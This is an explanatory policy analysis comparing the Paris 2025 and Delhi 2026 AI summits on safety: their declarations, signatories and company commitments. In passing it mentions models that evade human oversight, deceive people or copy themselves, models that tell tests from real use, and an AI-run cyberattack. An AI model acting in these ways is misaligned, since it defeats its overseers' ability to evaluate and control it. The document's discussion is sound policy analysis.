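# Did the 2026 Delhi AI Impact Summit advance AI safety more than Paris 2025?

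## The four summits and the competing answers

Governments have held four global summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The Bletchley and Seoul meetings dealt mostly with the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The hosts in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi a year later put investment, access and development first. Observers disagree about which of the two later summits did more for AI safety. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or people losing control of them.

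There are four competing answers. People who worked on Delhi's safety programme say Delhi did more because it fitted safety to the needs of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). Campaigners for stronger safeguards reply that Delhi continued a retreat from safety that began in Paris. Some governance researchers doubt that either summit could matter much while companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI. The Trump administration objects to the question itself because it considers safety a poor use of a summit's time.

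### From Bletchley to Delhi

| Summit | Dates | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit |

The British hosts deliberately kept Bletchley small, capping it at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. They wanted politicians and the heads of AI companies to confront the possible existential risks of advanced AI. The resulting declaration, which both the US and China joined, acknowledged loss of control as a concern. Seoul added safety commitments from industry, which sixteen frontier developers endorsed, according to Bello (2026) in *Recommendations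 for the AI Impact Summit*.

Emmanuel Macron's government changed the focus of the summits in Paris. CSIS interprets "Action" in the Paris title as meaning adoption of AI, and the programme included innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

India went further in the same direction and opened the summit to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's IndiaAI Mission and was a lead organiser, described three goals to the AI policy publication Transformer: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as the world's AI service provider, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms. Seven working groups divided up the agenda,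 and one dealt with safe and trusted AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Safety and security

Three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, would become the AI Security Institute. AI security is a narrower idea than AI safety, and means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting countries from threats that AI enables. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained the new name in a letter to a parliamentary committee, giving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of such threats.

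Each of Kyle's examples involves a human wrongdoer. The word "security" fits less easily when a model causes a disaster through a fault or escapes its developers' control, though both cases are central to safety. Governments can therefore endorse a text that gives serious attention to security but omits loss of control. However, some people use "security risks" loosely to mean both deliberate misuse and these other failures.

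### How safety researchers judged Paris

Criticism of the Paris summit began before it opened. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January 2025. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing of AI systems. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which frontier models would pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit. The draft did not mention thresholds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". His criticism also applies to the final statement, which was identical to the draft according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

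Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted the next one to address keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's growing security risks, and its disruption of the economy. The security risks he listed included terrorists misusing a model and the "autonomous risks" of powerful systems. He asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure what models can do in cyberattacks, in weapons development and when acting on their own.

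Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, told Davies (2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*) that such empty wording was a step backwards for international collaboration. According to the Deccan Herald, he thought the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments of Bletchley and Seoul into a requirement that companies test new systems before release and share the results. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the lead author of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks, wrote that the evidence required leaders to take major risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed its chance to do so.

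Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, took a milder view. She told Axios, in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results brought no tangible progress. CSIS supports her point about the conversations, since it reports that some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of human control. But the critics cared about the official outcome, and on that she conceded their point. A later summit could therefore improve on Paris without achieving very much.

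### Delhi did more

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group in Delhi, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Nidhi Singh, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, interviewed him four months later. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) reject the view that the summit moved away from safety. They argue that discussion of safety took a different form when it reached the Global South, and that much of the Western press failed to recognise it.

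Ravindran says existential risk is a reasonable topic for countries that do not depend on AI for basic services. But where AI could bring better health care and schooling to people who lack them, he says opening with a minute probability of extinction is "not the right way to frame it". He thinks governments there should encourage deployment and work out the guardrails as it proceeds. He also prefers to talk about trust, which he considers broader than safety because it requires both that an AI system be safe and that people be able to see that it is. He includes job losses in the same discussion because he does not think AI is ready to act independently in the roles it might take over.

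Ravindran also estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events focused on "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's notes to the episode list safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, but omit access. The difference matters because a session on cheaper computing power would count towards Ravindran's total but has little to do with preventing serious harm. His estimate was also an impression given in conversation. It can't be used to measure how much of the Delhi summit concerned safety in the sense that Bletchley's organisers had in mind.

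The two hosts' treatment of safety is better evidence. Anne Bouverot, who ran the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and her programme relegated the International AI Safety Report to a side event. Delhi had an official working group on safety, and Bengio presented the new edition of the report at the summit. According to Asianet Newsable, the group AI Safety Connect also announced a ministerial-level panel on safety coordination as part of the main proceedings.

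Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the event, predicted on similar grounds that Delhi might be "a marginal improvement on Paris". Abhishek Singh had told the publication that frontier model safety was still up for discussion. This was a sceptic's forecast of few concrete results, so it supports Ravindran's ranking of the two summits but little of his enthusiasm.

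Russell is one of the few people on record about both summits. He spoke of "negligence" after Paris in 2025, but called the Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said it was a good sign that there were any at all. His tone had clearly softened, though he was now judging voluntary commitments rather than a text by governments.

### Delhi continued the retreat

Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that child safety, national security and loss of control came up in the corridors in Delhi with more urgency than ever, but "didn't make it to the official outcome". His complaint shows the main weakness in Ravindran's case, which is that a count of sessions measures only what people discussed.

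Developments in the year between the summits make the omission look worse. Bello, Brakel's colleague, described the new evidence in her paper for the Delhi organisers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large-scale cyberattack in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, so testing before release might miss dangerous abilities. She asked the hosts to give senior officials a closed-door briefing on such attacks, and asked governments to commit to measures against large-scale risks, with matching safety guarantees from developers. According to Brakel, the official results fell well short of that.

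Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, focuses on corporate power. In an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today, she called the non-binding declaration that governments endorsed at the end of the Delhi summit "another round of generic voluntary promises". The US signed it after refusing to sign the one in Paris. To Kak, this showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

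Her inference is a better argument against Delhi than for Paris. According to CSIS, the US reportedly disliked the Paris text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A refusal on those grounds does not make the Paris statement stronger on safety.

Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, objected that the word safety "keeps missing from the title" and feared it was missing from the agenda too. He spoke on the Wednesday of the summit, three days before the declaration appeared, so he was judging the programme rather than the result. His co-founder Nicolas Miailhe had earlier told Transformer that an organiser with seven working groups ought to push one thing, maybe two, and that the breadth threatened to dilute what Bletchley had started.

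These critics argue that Delhi's organisers could have reversed course but did not. None of them claims that Paris achieved more, so someone could accept their argument and still rank Delhi slightly ahead.

### Neither summit mattered much

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the comparison matters little. Companies build and deploy frontier systems in the US, to a small extent in China, and "basically nowhere else", he told Perrigo (2026) in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. He argues that other governments therefore cannot force a global conversation, and that the countries that matter do not need anyone else's opinion. According to Nolan, the US and China have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If Leicht is right, dozens of signatures from countries without a frontier developer do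 not change how companies train and release dangerous models.

Lucia Velasco, of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, questioned in comments to Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind in AI development. She also argued that it would not make sense to talk with every government about the newest model in a particular facility that has shown signs of rogue behaviour. In 2025 she and her co-authors proposed two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries and companies would handle the governance and safety of advanced AI, while a broad forum would consider how the technology can serve the public interest.

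Transformer places Bletchley and Seoul close to the core track and Paris and Delhi close to the broad one, where the UN and others already do similar work. On this view, even an excellent summit in Delhi might have contributed little to frontier safety, because the organisers had invited too many governments for a candid discussion of it.

Politicians from middle-sized powers dispute the premise. Dick Schoof, then prime minister of the Netherlands, said in Delhi that such countries are not "powerless spectators", because the AI supply chain depends on them too. Bello proposed that large markets pool their buying power to demand testing before release, and pointed to India's 900 million consumers. These countries may have such leverage, but nobody used it in Delhi. Nolan found that people who had hoped for a working coalition of middle powers left the summit unimpressed by the lack of concrete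 progress.

A small core forum would also be difficult, because both big powers have to want it. The US delegation came to Delhi to reject global governance, and Perrigo describes China as all but absent from the summit, which coincided with Chinese New Year. One governance expert gave Transformer a more modest reason to value the broad meetings, which is that a standing summit will already exist if something terrible happens in 2029 and everyone agrees that governments must act.

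### Safety is the wrong yardstick

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already on top and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He made four points: American AI would remain the global standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. He was open to international rules, provided that they foster the technology instead of strangling it.

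A year later, at the Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) welcomed the move from safety to action to impact but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic, because too many international forums kept up an atmosphere of fear. His main argument, aimed at the developing countries in attendance, was that a policy built on safety and "speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches incumbents and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that the world had left this source of abundance unrealised for decades.

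Kratsios opposed treating safety as an international project, but he said a lack of public trust was one of two things slowing AI adoption in America, and he announced an initiative on standards for secure AI agents.

Abhishek Singh made a gentler version of the case. He told Transformer that the organisers still recognised the risks, but that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley and "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That is accurate but proves little, because the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2023 could not. In the week before his remark appeared, both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that they were no longer sure their newest models were free of serious dangers. By June, Nidhi Singh was describing models that find software vulnerabilities on their own and exploit them in several steps, abilities that would have seemed speculative a year earlier.

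Some academics object only to the part of safety that concerns human extinction. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, considers existential risk a distraction from nearer dangers, such as amateurs developing biological weapons, and wants public testing institutes to keep working on those. The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, also welcomed the shift away from talk of existential threats. MacCarthy's position differs greatly from Vance's. Preventing a biological attack is AI safety by any ordinary definition, so he too could fault a summit that did nothing about it.

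### Where the camps part

Much of the disagreement is about the value of a non-binding declaration and the signatures on it. Kak takes the American signature in Delhi as a sign that the declaration requires nothing of industry. Brookings takes the same signature as a sign that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation, even while the administration rejects binding rules.

The camps also disagree about whether the companies' Delhi pledges on usage data and testing in more languages concern safety at all. Ravindran thinks they do, because a government that cannot measure how people use AI does not know what to worry about. Perrigo noted that the pledges did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks.

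Ravindran's working group at the Delhi summit left plans for a Trusted AI Commons (a shared collection of testing tools and good practice) and a guidance note for governments. The Paris summit also left lasting initiatives, including Current AI, which builds public-interest AI, and ROOST, a repository of open online safety tools.

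## What the declarations say and who signed them

Governments adopted five main texts at the four summits, because leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts in Seoul. None is binding, but the wording still matters because it records what a large group of governments would admit in public about the dangers of AI, and critics can hold them to it later.

### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people deliberately misuse a model or because a model fails to do what humans intend (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought AI could also amplify disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility"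 for safety, including testing, and resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

Six months later in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). They backed efforts to create or expand safety institutes and build networks between them, and attached an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety. They also described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". The agenda had therefore begun to broaden before the Paris summit, though critics tend to date the change to Paris.

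The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the following day, gets less attention but is the most specific of the five texts. In it, 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks. A model might give terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Neither the Paris nor the Delhi text is nearly as detailed.

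The plan to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit also comes from the ministers' text. The UK Government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' wording is softer. They "plan to collaborate" and call the deadline an "ambition", so it would be slightly unfair to accuse the Paris hosts of breaking a promise.

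Still, the final Paris statement does not mention thresholds or report what became of the work on them. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had both endorsed the ministers' text nine months earlier. India's own declaration at Delhi does not mention thresholds either. The ministers had also looked forward to the full International AI Safety Report before Paris, and CSIS records that it came out a week ahead of the summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the Delhi declaration refers to the report.

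### Counting the word "safety"

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in Delhi's.

Mentions of safety did fall overall, but the table's Seoul figure needs correcting. Bletchley's 15 is right if one counts both "safe" and "safety" in the body of the text. On the same basis, the Seoul leaders' declaration has 12. It reaches 14 only if one also counts its title and the word "safeguards", and counting titles would raise Bletchley to 16. The table also leaves out the Seoul ministers' statement, where the two words occur 25 times (once in "social safety nets"). Across the two Seoul texts, governments wrote about safety at least as much in 2024 as in 2023, and the drop came in Paris.

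The six Paris references are also weaker than their number suggests, because only two have any content. "Safe" occurs twice, between "ethical" and "secure" in a repeated string of adjectives. One "safety" is part of the name of the Bletchley summit, and another is in a list of subjects for global reflection, along with gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. In the remaining two references, signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety" and credit the earlier summits with advancing cooperation on AI safety.

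A gap of six to nothing therefore exaggerates how much more the Paris signatories committed themselves to.

### Paris and Delhi compared

Both summits' declarations have three sentences on AI safety. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the Paris sentences. Besides the line on trust and safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They also pledged to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. Harm to information integrity was the only risk from AI systems that they named, although many of the same governments had written about biological weapons and deceptive models less than a year before.

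Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Her description is fair, since the statement praises those commitments but adds nothing to them.

The relevant section of the Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI". Signatories described "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the foundation of trust and of social and economic benefits. They recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "harm", or the names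 of the three earlier summits.

Some accounts of the text are more positive than its wording justifies. The AFP report in Free Malaysia Today described a cautious tone on dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but none of those dangers appears in the declaration. The nearest phrase is "potential security aspects", which signatories thought it important to understand better, but the declaration doesn't specify what these are.

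Cybersecurity and biotechnology were already Bletchley's chief concerns, and in Seoul the ministers used the phrase "safety and security" in four paragraphs. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' argument that India broadened the summits' earlier focus on safety to include security. India kept "security" but dropped "safety", which also covers malfunction and loss of control.

The Delhi wording has some merit. "Robust" has a technical meaning: a robust model keeps working properly when it is given unusual inputs or attacked. A shared collection of testing tools is also more concrete than anything in the Paris paragraph on safety. However, signatories only "recognize the development" of the collection and did not commit to using or funding it.

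In the Delhi declaration, governments mostly "take note" of initiatives, whereas at Bletchley they used "resolve" four times for things they intended to do together. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the Delhi text, compared with once in the Paris declaration. The one thing governments said in Delhi that they "will" do is work to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, and even that comes with a proviso about national sovereignty.

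On wording alone, the Paris declaration was slightly better for safety. Its signatories admitted that AI poses at least one risk and stood by what governments and companies had agreed in 2023 and 2024. Anyone who wants to revive the Seoul thresholds at the Geneva summit can cite the Paris declaration, but not the Delhi one, as evidence that governments still valued the earlier work.

### When negotiators fixed the wording

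Surviving drafts of the Delhi declaration count against one possible excuse for it, that the hosts weakened the text at the last minute to win over the United States. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, six days before the summit opened, has exactly the same section on security as the final version. The Council sent the same text to delegations for the EU's endorsement in a second document, dated 13 February. India delayed publication by a day at the end of the summit, but its government said this was to collect more signatures.

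Nothing said in Delhi changed the official language on safety, because the relevant paragraph was already finished when Bengio presented his report and the working group met. Similarly, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contained the final paragraph on safety three days before the Paris summit began. People who hope to influence such a text during the summit are probably too late.

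What happened before 10 February is less clear. The cover note on that day's draft calls it "revised", so an earlier version must have existed. By mid-January, the European Commission had told member states that it intended to enter talks on a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). No version from those weeks appears to be public, so India may have proposed language on safety that other governments removed, but it is equally possible that India never proposed any.

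### Who signed

| Text | Uses of "safe" and "safety" | Countries | US | UK | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 12 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 25 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 to 61 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The word counts cover the body of each text, without titles or headings. The EU endorsed all five, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration in October 2024.

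Published signatory totals for the Paris and Delhi summits vary widely, partly because governments kept signing after the closing ceremonies and partly because some writers include organisations. The first Paris list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice. It also has 15 organisations, among them the AI company Hugging Face. A later Paris list, on the Canadian prime minister's website, has 58 different countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs together, whereas Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* has 61 countries and two blocs, or 63 in all.

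The Delhi figures are easier to reconcile. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India announced 88 signatories on 21 February, 86 of them countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest official list adds Colombia and has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus those two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

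By any of these counts, Delhi had the most signatories of the series. Thirty-nine of them were not on the 58-country Paris list, most of them developing countries such as Ethiopia, Nepal, Peru and Tanzania. The Delhi declaration is also the first of these texts since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. Anyone who agrees with Leicht that only those two countries matter should give Delhi some credit for that.

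Delhi also lost eight signatories from that Paris list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, the Vatican and the African Union Commission. Nigeria's absence is the most surprising, because it had endorsed Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' statement and Paris. A missing name does not prove that a government objected, and a few countries may simply not have got round to signing. But the absence of Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, weakens India's claim to have brought the Global South into the process.

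### Why Britain and America changed their minds

The British government gave two explanations for refusing to sign the Paris statement. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, first said that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest. The government then complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security, Hallam (2025) reported that day in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

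By that standard, Britain should have refused the Delhi declaration too. The Delhi text does not contain the word "governance", whereas the Paris signatories reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. On national security, it has only a vague line about potential security aspects. Britain signed anyway and does not appear to have publicly explained why. The UK Government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), which set out its aims for the summit, concentrated on growth, jobs and public services.

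Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, suspected in 2025 that Britain might simply be trying to stay on good terms with Donald Trump and American investors. She told Computer Weekly that she could not tell whether the government disliked any particular part of the Paris text. Britain's choice matched Washington's in both Paris and Delhi, which fits her suspicion. But two decisions are not much evidence, and a government that now valued AI mainly for growth had its own reasons to like the Delhi agenda.

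The American reversal is easier to explain from the texts. The Delhi declaration has little of the Paris language that reportedly put Washington off, and almost nothing else that the Trump administration was known to dislike. It omits the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "environment", as well as the long Paris list of work by the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies.

Brookings and Kak disagree over what the American signature means. The administration has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations and could easily have stayed out of this declaration too. Brookings claims only that signing "might" reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation.

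The text better supports Kak's reading, that the US signature shows how little the declaration requires of industry. A signature can show willingness to cooperate only if the signatory accepts something it would rather have avoided, and there is no sign that the US did. At the same summit, it signed a separate declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". A request for modest help with shared safety tests would have tested Brookings' theory, but the summit declaration included none. Still, Kak infers more than she can prove about safety in particular. The reported US objections to Paris concerned other matters, so the US might have accepted a sentence about severe risks if India had proposed one.

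### What the extra signatures are worth

Wide support can be useful for safety. The effects of a dangerous model would reach beyond the country that built it, and governments that only import AI can still demand evidence of testing before they buy it. If 90 countries had agreed that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, they would have found it easier to make such demands together.

The list of countries endorsing the Delhi declaration is so broad partly because governments are free to interpret the text as they like. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran, Israel and the United States. On 20 February, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) linked the EU's endorsement to strengthening global AI governance. The same day, Kratsios told the summit that the United States rejected global governance entirely. The EU and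 the United States then both endorsed the declaration without having to give anything up.

The Seoul ministers' statement suggests that developing countries would have been willing to sign a declaration about frontier risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed its passages on biological weapons and models that evade oversight. The statement also covered access, education and the digital divide, so governments did not have to choose between development and safety.

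China's position is harder to judge because it took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. However, both China and the United States, then under Joe Biden, had accepted the language about catastrophic harm at Bletchley. If India had repeated that language in Delhi, the United States might not have signed, but doing so would have shown how many of the other 89 countries were still willing to sign a text that included it.

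## What the companies promised

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a promise from them could do more for safety than a declaration by governments. They made their main summit promises in Seoul in 2024 and in Delhi in 2026. The 2025 Paris summit was the deadline for some of the Seoul promises.

### The Seoul baseline

Sixteen companies first signed the Seoul commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to decide in advance how much severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and to explain how it chose that threshold. It also agreed to assess its models before release and, where appropriate, during training, and to use safeguards to keep the risk below the threshold. If no safeguards could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model.

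Suppose a company decides that it will not tolerate a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, and testing shows that its new model can do this. The company might train the model to refuse these requests and test again whether the refusals hold up. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. The company could go ahead only when it judged the remaining risk to be below its threshold.

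The companies also promised that by the Paris summit they would each publish a safety framework setting out these thresholds and responses. Outsiders could then compare each company's conduct with its published rules.

The Seoul commitments went much further than what companies had offered at Bletchley. Eight of the sixteen Seoul signatories had agreed at Bletchley to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Bletchley companies were also mostly Western, while the Seoul signatories included Naver of South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

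The main weakness was that each company set its own thresholds. Tech Monitor (2024) pointed out that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. Two companies could therefore find the same dangerous ability in their models, make opposite decisions about release, and both say they had kept their promises. Shared thresholds from governments might have solved this. Ministers had planned to propose some before Paris, but the Paris statement included none.

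### Paris as a deadline

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, though xAI, Elon Musk's company, had published only a draft. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

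Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google released its own a few days before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments can't explain all ten frameworks. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, which suggests that setting one made a difference.

The Paris summit statement noted that companies had made voluntary commitments, but it did not list which companies had produced a framework or assess the frameworks' quality. Companies that missed the deadline faced no official criticism, and those that published vague documents were treated the same as those that published detailed ones.

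The statement also contained no new safety pledge from companies. A month earlier, Carnegie Endowment (2025) had hoped that more Chinese developers would use the summit to sign the Seoul commitments, which only one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had signed in Seoul. It thought wider Chinese participation could lay the groundwork for an international consensus among companies, and so offer an informal route to basic rules. Zhipu.ai's own lack of a framework shows that such a consensus was still far off.

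The Paris summit deserves some credit for what companies published, but mostly because governments and companies had made it the deadline nine months earlier. France could easily have added a public review.

### After the deadline

Companies can change their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, the month of the Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of whether its competitors did.

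There is a reasonable argument for such changes. If one careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful developers may release the same dangerous models anyway. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold had no exception for what competitors were doing. It was valuable because it would apply even when stopping would hurt the company.

It is less clear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. They allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. A company can therefore weaken its framework openly and still claim to be within the terms, so the commitments are not a firm promise to stop.

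Since January 2026, California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law gives the idea behind the Seoul commitments more force than either later summit did, at least for the companies it covers. But the companies still write the frameworks, so the law does not restore the promise to pause.

### What companies signed in Delhi

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduces "two significant commitments" and then lists four, but the third and fourth only repeat parts of the second.

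First, companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised, aggregated data, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity without seeing what any individual typed. According to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026), they can release the figures themselves or through international collaborations. The deadline is the next summit. In *The Big Picture* (2026), The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7.

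The second commitment is to improve evaluations across languages, cultures and practical uses. Companies and governments will work together on datasets, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and expertise for languages that existing tests cover poorly. India's technology ministry said participants would keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and evaluation methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

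That flexibility makes sense up to a point, because a good test of medical advice in Tamil will differ from a good test of legal advice in Swahili. But it also makes the promise hard to break. The published descriptions set no minimum number of languages and no standard for models to meet. A company could find that its model performs badly in Nepali, release it in Nepal anyway and still have kept its promise.

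Ravindran, who chaired the summit's safety working group, accepts that the pledges require little. He said on a podcast with Singh that the organisers had kept them "lightweight", and he thought it important simply to have a headline commitment to consider the Global South. The pledges were not one of his working group's two deliverables, and no companies took part in the group.

### Who signed and who refused

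Thirteen companies and organisations signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven of them. Seven are large foreign developers that had also signed in Seoul, and the other four are Indian.

| Companies | Signed in Seoul, 2024 | Framework by March 2025 | Named as signing in Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
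| G42, Naver | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Draft only | No |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | Yes | No | No |
| BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket | No | No | Yes |

The ceremony does not show who the other two were, because Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage by first name only. "Sundar", "Sam" and "Dario" are easy to identify as the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but "Andrew" is too common a name to identify the person.

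Ravindran also said that two companies had declined to sign, which "unfortunately sidetracked" the process. He did not name them or say why they declined. A company might have objected to the first pledge because usage data can be commercially sensitive, but that is a guess.

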